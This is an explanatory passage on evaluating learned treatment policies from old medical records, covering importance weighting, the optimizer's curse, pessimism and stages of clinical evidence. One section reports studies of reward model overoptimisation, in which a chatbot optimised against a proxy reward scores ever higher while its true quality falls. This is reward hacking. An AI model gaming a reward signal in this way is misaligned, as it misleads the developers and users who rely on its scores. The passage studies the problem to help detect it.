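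I would want another trial before acting on the second row. Its result depends on how older children respond. The model did worst for children aged 13 to 15 who had finished sixth grade but were behind in school. It overestimated their attendance with the subsidy by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, although these groups were small. The simulations also hold children's wages fixed. If wages rose by 25% as children left work, the original subsidy would produce only 85% of the predicted gain for girls and 69% for boys.

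### Scoring a new policy on old records

Doctors rarely have a randomised experiment to predict. They usually have to judge a new treatment policy on the records of patients treated under the old one, which is called off-policy evaluation. A common method extends the one-step weights used earlier for a single drug. If π is the new policy and e the logging policy, patient i's record gets the weight

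wᵢ = Π π(aₜ|sₜ) / e(aₜ|sₜ)

where the product runs over every decision in the record. If Gᵢ is the discounted total reward in that record, the estimated value of the new policy is

Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) used this method on intensive care records of up to 80 hours. With one decision every four hours, as in the AI Clinician, an 80-hour record has 20 decisions.

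Suppose the new policy always recommends a particular dose, and clinicians chose that dose 80% of the time, independently at each step. The chance that they did so 20 times running is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. Of 10,000 patients, some 115 have records that agree throughout. Each of them stands for about 87 patients, and the other 9,885 count for nothing. If clinicians had agreed with the policy only half the time, about one record in a million would count. (In practice, a doctor who agrees at noon is more likely to agree at four o'clock, so the loss is usually less severe.)

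The effective sample size measures this loss:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If nine patients have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 91, the ten records count as only about 1.2 equally weighted ones. An impressive estimate fails this check if its effective sample size is tiny, however many patients the hospital treated.

Sun and Tang avoided weights of zero by evaluating a softened policy, which follows the recommendation 90% of the time and otherwise acts as the clinicians would. In the example above, a record with one disagreement then counts about a twelfth as much as a record with none, and the effective sample size rises from about 115 to about 250. The estimate is steadier, but it no longer describes exactly the policy the researchers want to use.

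The logging policy is another source of error because nobody wrote it down. Sun and Tang estimated it from what clinicians did with similar patients. If an analyst estimates the probability of a dose at 75% when it was really 80%, the error is small for one decision, but repeated over 20 decisions it multiplies the weight by 3.6. If this happens for only one kind of patient, those patients count far too much.

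Shorter steps make the multiplication worse, since an 80-hour record with hourly decisions has 80 factors. But longer steps can hide rapid changes in a patient's condition. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours and found that policies learned with one- and two-hour steps did best overall under one of two training methods. That result also comes from weighted records, with the largest weights capped, so it is a stronger reason to question the usual four-hour step than to adopt a one-hour step.

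Another approach avoids the long product by estimating the value function directly, but the estimate's accuracy is hard to check. Rawat and Rust point out that testing how nearly the estimated values satisfy the Bellman equation can be misleading when β is close to 1. If β is 0.99 and every value is 100 too high, the two sides of the equation differ by only 1. This error would not change which actions the policy recommends, but the policy's claimed benefit would be badly wrong.

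In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues compared 33 evaluation methods in eight simulated environments. They could find each policy's true value by running it 10,000 times, which a hospital cannot do. No method was consistently best. Weighted averages like the one above tended to be more accurate than unbiased versions, and a method that estimates values directly did best when data were scarce. They also warn that analysts can't tune these methods outside a simulator, because the true values are unknown.

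Zhao advises researchers to publish the effective sample size and to report any disagreement between estimators as a finding. The policy should also be tested on records that were not used to choose it.

### What a good score can't show

All these methods add up the reward the analyst supplied, so if that reward measures the wrong thing, even a perfect evaluation will too.

Suppose a hospital's reward is minus the number of days each patient stays. A new policy sends patients home after 6 days instead of 8, and 15% of them soon return as emergencies, compared with 10% before. Off-policy evaluation would correctly estimate an improvement of 2 days, but it would not count the extra emergencies, however many records it used.

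The hospital can catch this by scoring the policy on outcomes that are not in its reward, such as readmissions, disability and patients' own ratings. A policy that does better on its reward but worse on most of these outcomes is probably exploiting a gap in the reward. This check covers only recorded outcomes.

### Why the best-looking action disappoints

Even an estimated reward that measures the right thing contains errors, and choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to select the largest overestimates. Suppose 100 actions have the same true reward, and an analyst estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Any one estimate has only a 0.6% chance of being more than 2.5 too high, but the highest of the 100 is too high by about 2.5 on average. With 10 actions the average overestimate is 1.5, and with 1,000 it is 3.2.

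Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Choosing by the estimates is still useful. If the true rewards also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the action with the highest estimate out of 100 has an average estimate of about 3.5 and an average true reward of about 1.8. That is only half the estimate, but much better than the reward from an action picked at random.

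The overstatement builds up over a sequence of decisions. If the analyst makes 100 such comparisons in every state, and the actions don't affect what happens next, each period adds another 2.5. With β = 0.9, the total overstatement is 25.

Actions that people rarely took are especially likely to have the highest estimated reward. Suppose all 100 actions are equally good, but 90 are common, with estimates that have an error of 0.5, and 10 are rare, with estimates that have an error of 3. The highest estimate among the common actions will be about 1.2 too high, and the highest among the rare ones about 4.6 too high. A program that picks the action with the highest estimate will almost always choose a rare one, only because little is known about it.

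Estimating the winner's reward again from fresh records removes the overstatement caused by chance. It doesn't correct for confounding or a badly chosen outcome, since both will affect the new estimate too.

### Over-optimised reward models

The same thing happens when a chatbot learns from a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using language models that are now old. To avoid collecting huge numbers of human judgments, they used one large reward model in place of the human and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models.

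The smaller model's score kept rising as optimisation continued. The gold reward rose at first and then fell. When the chatbot wrote n answers and the smaller model picked the best, the change in the gold reward closely followed

d(b − cd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original one, which measures how far the chatbot has moved. The constants b and c depend on the reward model. The gold reward peaks at d = b/(2c) and returns to its starting value at d = b/c. With b = 1 and c = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Larger reward models and more training data generally allowed more optimisation before the gold reward fell.

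A developer who watched only the smaller model's score would not notice the problem. The fall was visible in the experiment because there was a gold reward to compare against. In ordinary use, a developer can instead keep asking people about the chatbot's new answers.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested a version of that remedy in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They repeatedly collected new feedback, retrained the reward model and optimised the chatbot again. Over-optimisation and the gains both tended to shrink from round to round, and chatbots that went wrong early often failed to recover unless training restarted from the original model. They too used a simulated judge, so neither study measures how far a reward model departs from what people want.

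### Pessimism and staying close to the records

One defence is to lower each estimate according to its uncertainty, for example by subtracting two standard deviations, which is 1 for a common action and 6 for a rare one. In the example with 90 common actions and 10 rare ones, the program then chooses a rare action only about one time in six. This pessimism makes the policy safer mainly by keeping it away from rare actions, so it also tends to miss good ones. If one of the rare actions really is better by 3, the program will miss it about six times in seven.

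A simpler version forbids any action that clinicians rarely chose in similar cases, as Sun and Tang's learning method does. Zhao warns that such caution can't repair a confounded comparison. If doctors often gave a drug to their healthiest patients, the drug is common in the records and its estimate can be precise, so a pessimistic program will still recommend it.

A developer can also penalise distance from the logging policy. For a single decision, if the penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy is

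π(a|s) ∝ e(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/λ)

Suppose doctors give a drug to 10% of patients, and its estimated reward is 2 higher than that of withholding it. Under the new policy, 45% of patients get the drug if λ = 1, and 15% if λ = 4. If doctors never gave the drug, no one gets it under the new policy, however high its estimated reward. Staying close to the doctors' policy limits both the damage from a wrong reward estimate and the benefit from a right one. In experiments by Gao and his co-authors, such a penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance from the original policy, so it worked much like stopping training early.

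As a side effect, these defences can make up for a wrong reward. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs on recorded behaviour with deliberately wrong rewards, including zero everywhere and the negative of the true reward. On many standard tasks the programs performed well, sometimes as well as programs trained on the true reward.

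The explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect data. Suppose a set of driving records contains long stretches of cars staying on the road and a few short records of bad driving that end in a crash. A pessimistic program assigns a very low value to anything outside the records, so it favors situations where the records continue. It learns to stay on the road even if its reward does not depend on doing so.

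This is convenient for safety, but it means that a policy's success doesn't show that the reward used to train it was correct. Researchers can check by retraining the program with a reward of zero or with shuffled rewards. If it does equally well, the estimated reward contributed nothing to the result, and there is no reason to trust that reward in an environment where the records are less informative.

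### Hard limits and the option to wait

Some harms are serious enough to rule out directly, and a limit on the average isn't always enough to do that. For example, a rule that at most 1% of patients may receive a dangerous dose would allow a program to give that dose to the same 1% every time. Zhao suggests limiting individual actions where a rare violation would be severe, and giving clinicians the authority to refuse.

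Zhao also argues that uncertainty should change what a system does. When its estimates are uncertain, a program can request another blood test, narrow its list of options or leave the decision to a doctor. It will then make fewer recommendations, but may be more useful than a program that always gives an answer. A program fails in this respect if it reports wide error margins and then recommends a dose anyway.

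None of this protects against forgetting to set a limit, or shows whether clinicians will follow the advice. Suppose a policy would change the treatment of 100 patients in every 1,000 and save 10 of them. If doctors accept 40% of the changes regardless of benefit, the policy saves 4. If they accept only the changes that matter least, it might save none. Singh and colleagues describe this as a common reason why policies that look optimal in simulation fail in use, although their proposed solution has also been tested only in simulation.

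### Stages of evidence in healthcare

In September 2026, Zhao arranged the evidence for a medical policy in six ordered stages. The last column of the table adds an example of failure at each stage.

| Stage | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? | The reward counts days in hospital but not readmissions |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Nobody recorded why the sickest patients got a different drug |
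| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | A handful of patients determine the result |
| Stress testing | Does it survive plausible changes? | A slightly different weight reverses the advice |
| Prospective study | Does it help in actual use? | Doctors ignore it, or patients do no better |
| Monitoring | Does the benefit last? | Treatment standards change and the policy doesn't |

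A prospective study follows patients from the time the program is introduced. At first, the program can make recommendations that nobody sees. This reveals missing data and shows how often the recommendations differ from doctors' decisions, but it can't show whether patients would benefit. The hospital can then let a few doctors see the recommendations, and finally compare patients treated with and without them, preferably assigning patients to the two groups at random.

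The last step, a trial, needs about 5,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 16% to 14%. A small pilot can show that a system is unusable, but it can't confirm a benefit of that size.

Health apps are much easier to test. In a micro-randomised trial, the app repeatedly randomises whether to send each person a message. With fifty people and five decisions each per day, a six-week trial would provide 10,500 randomised decisions. Zhao credits the HeartSteps studies of physical activity with helping to establish this design. But the outcome in these trials is usually a short-term proxy.

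For treatment policies, most of the evidence still comes from old records, often one or two intensive care databases. Zhao considers prospective evaluations too scarce, and their outcomes too varied, to combine into an average effect. So there are many estimates of the sepsis policies' value but little evidence that the policies save lives. Zhao recommends that every study name the highest stage it has reached, which would make it harder to mistake a simulation for a clinical result.

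Monitoring continues after a successful trial because the policy changes the data that later analysts will use. Suppose a clinic stops calling patients who seemed to gain little from its reminders. It then has no new evidence about whether calls would help them, and their worse attendance may look like proof that they are not worth calling. The clinic could avoid this by continuing to call a small random share of them. Some of those calls would go to people who don't need them, but the clinic would find out if its estimate was wrong.
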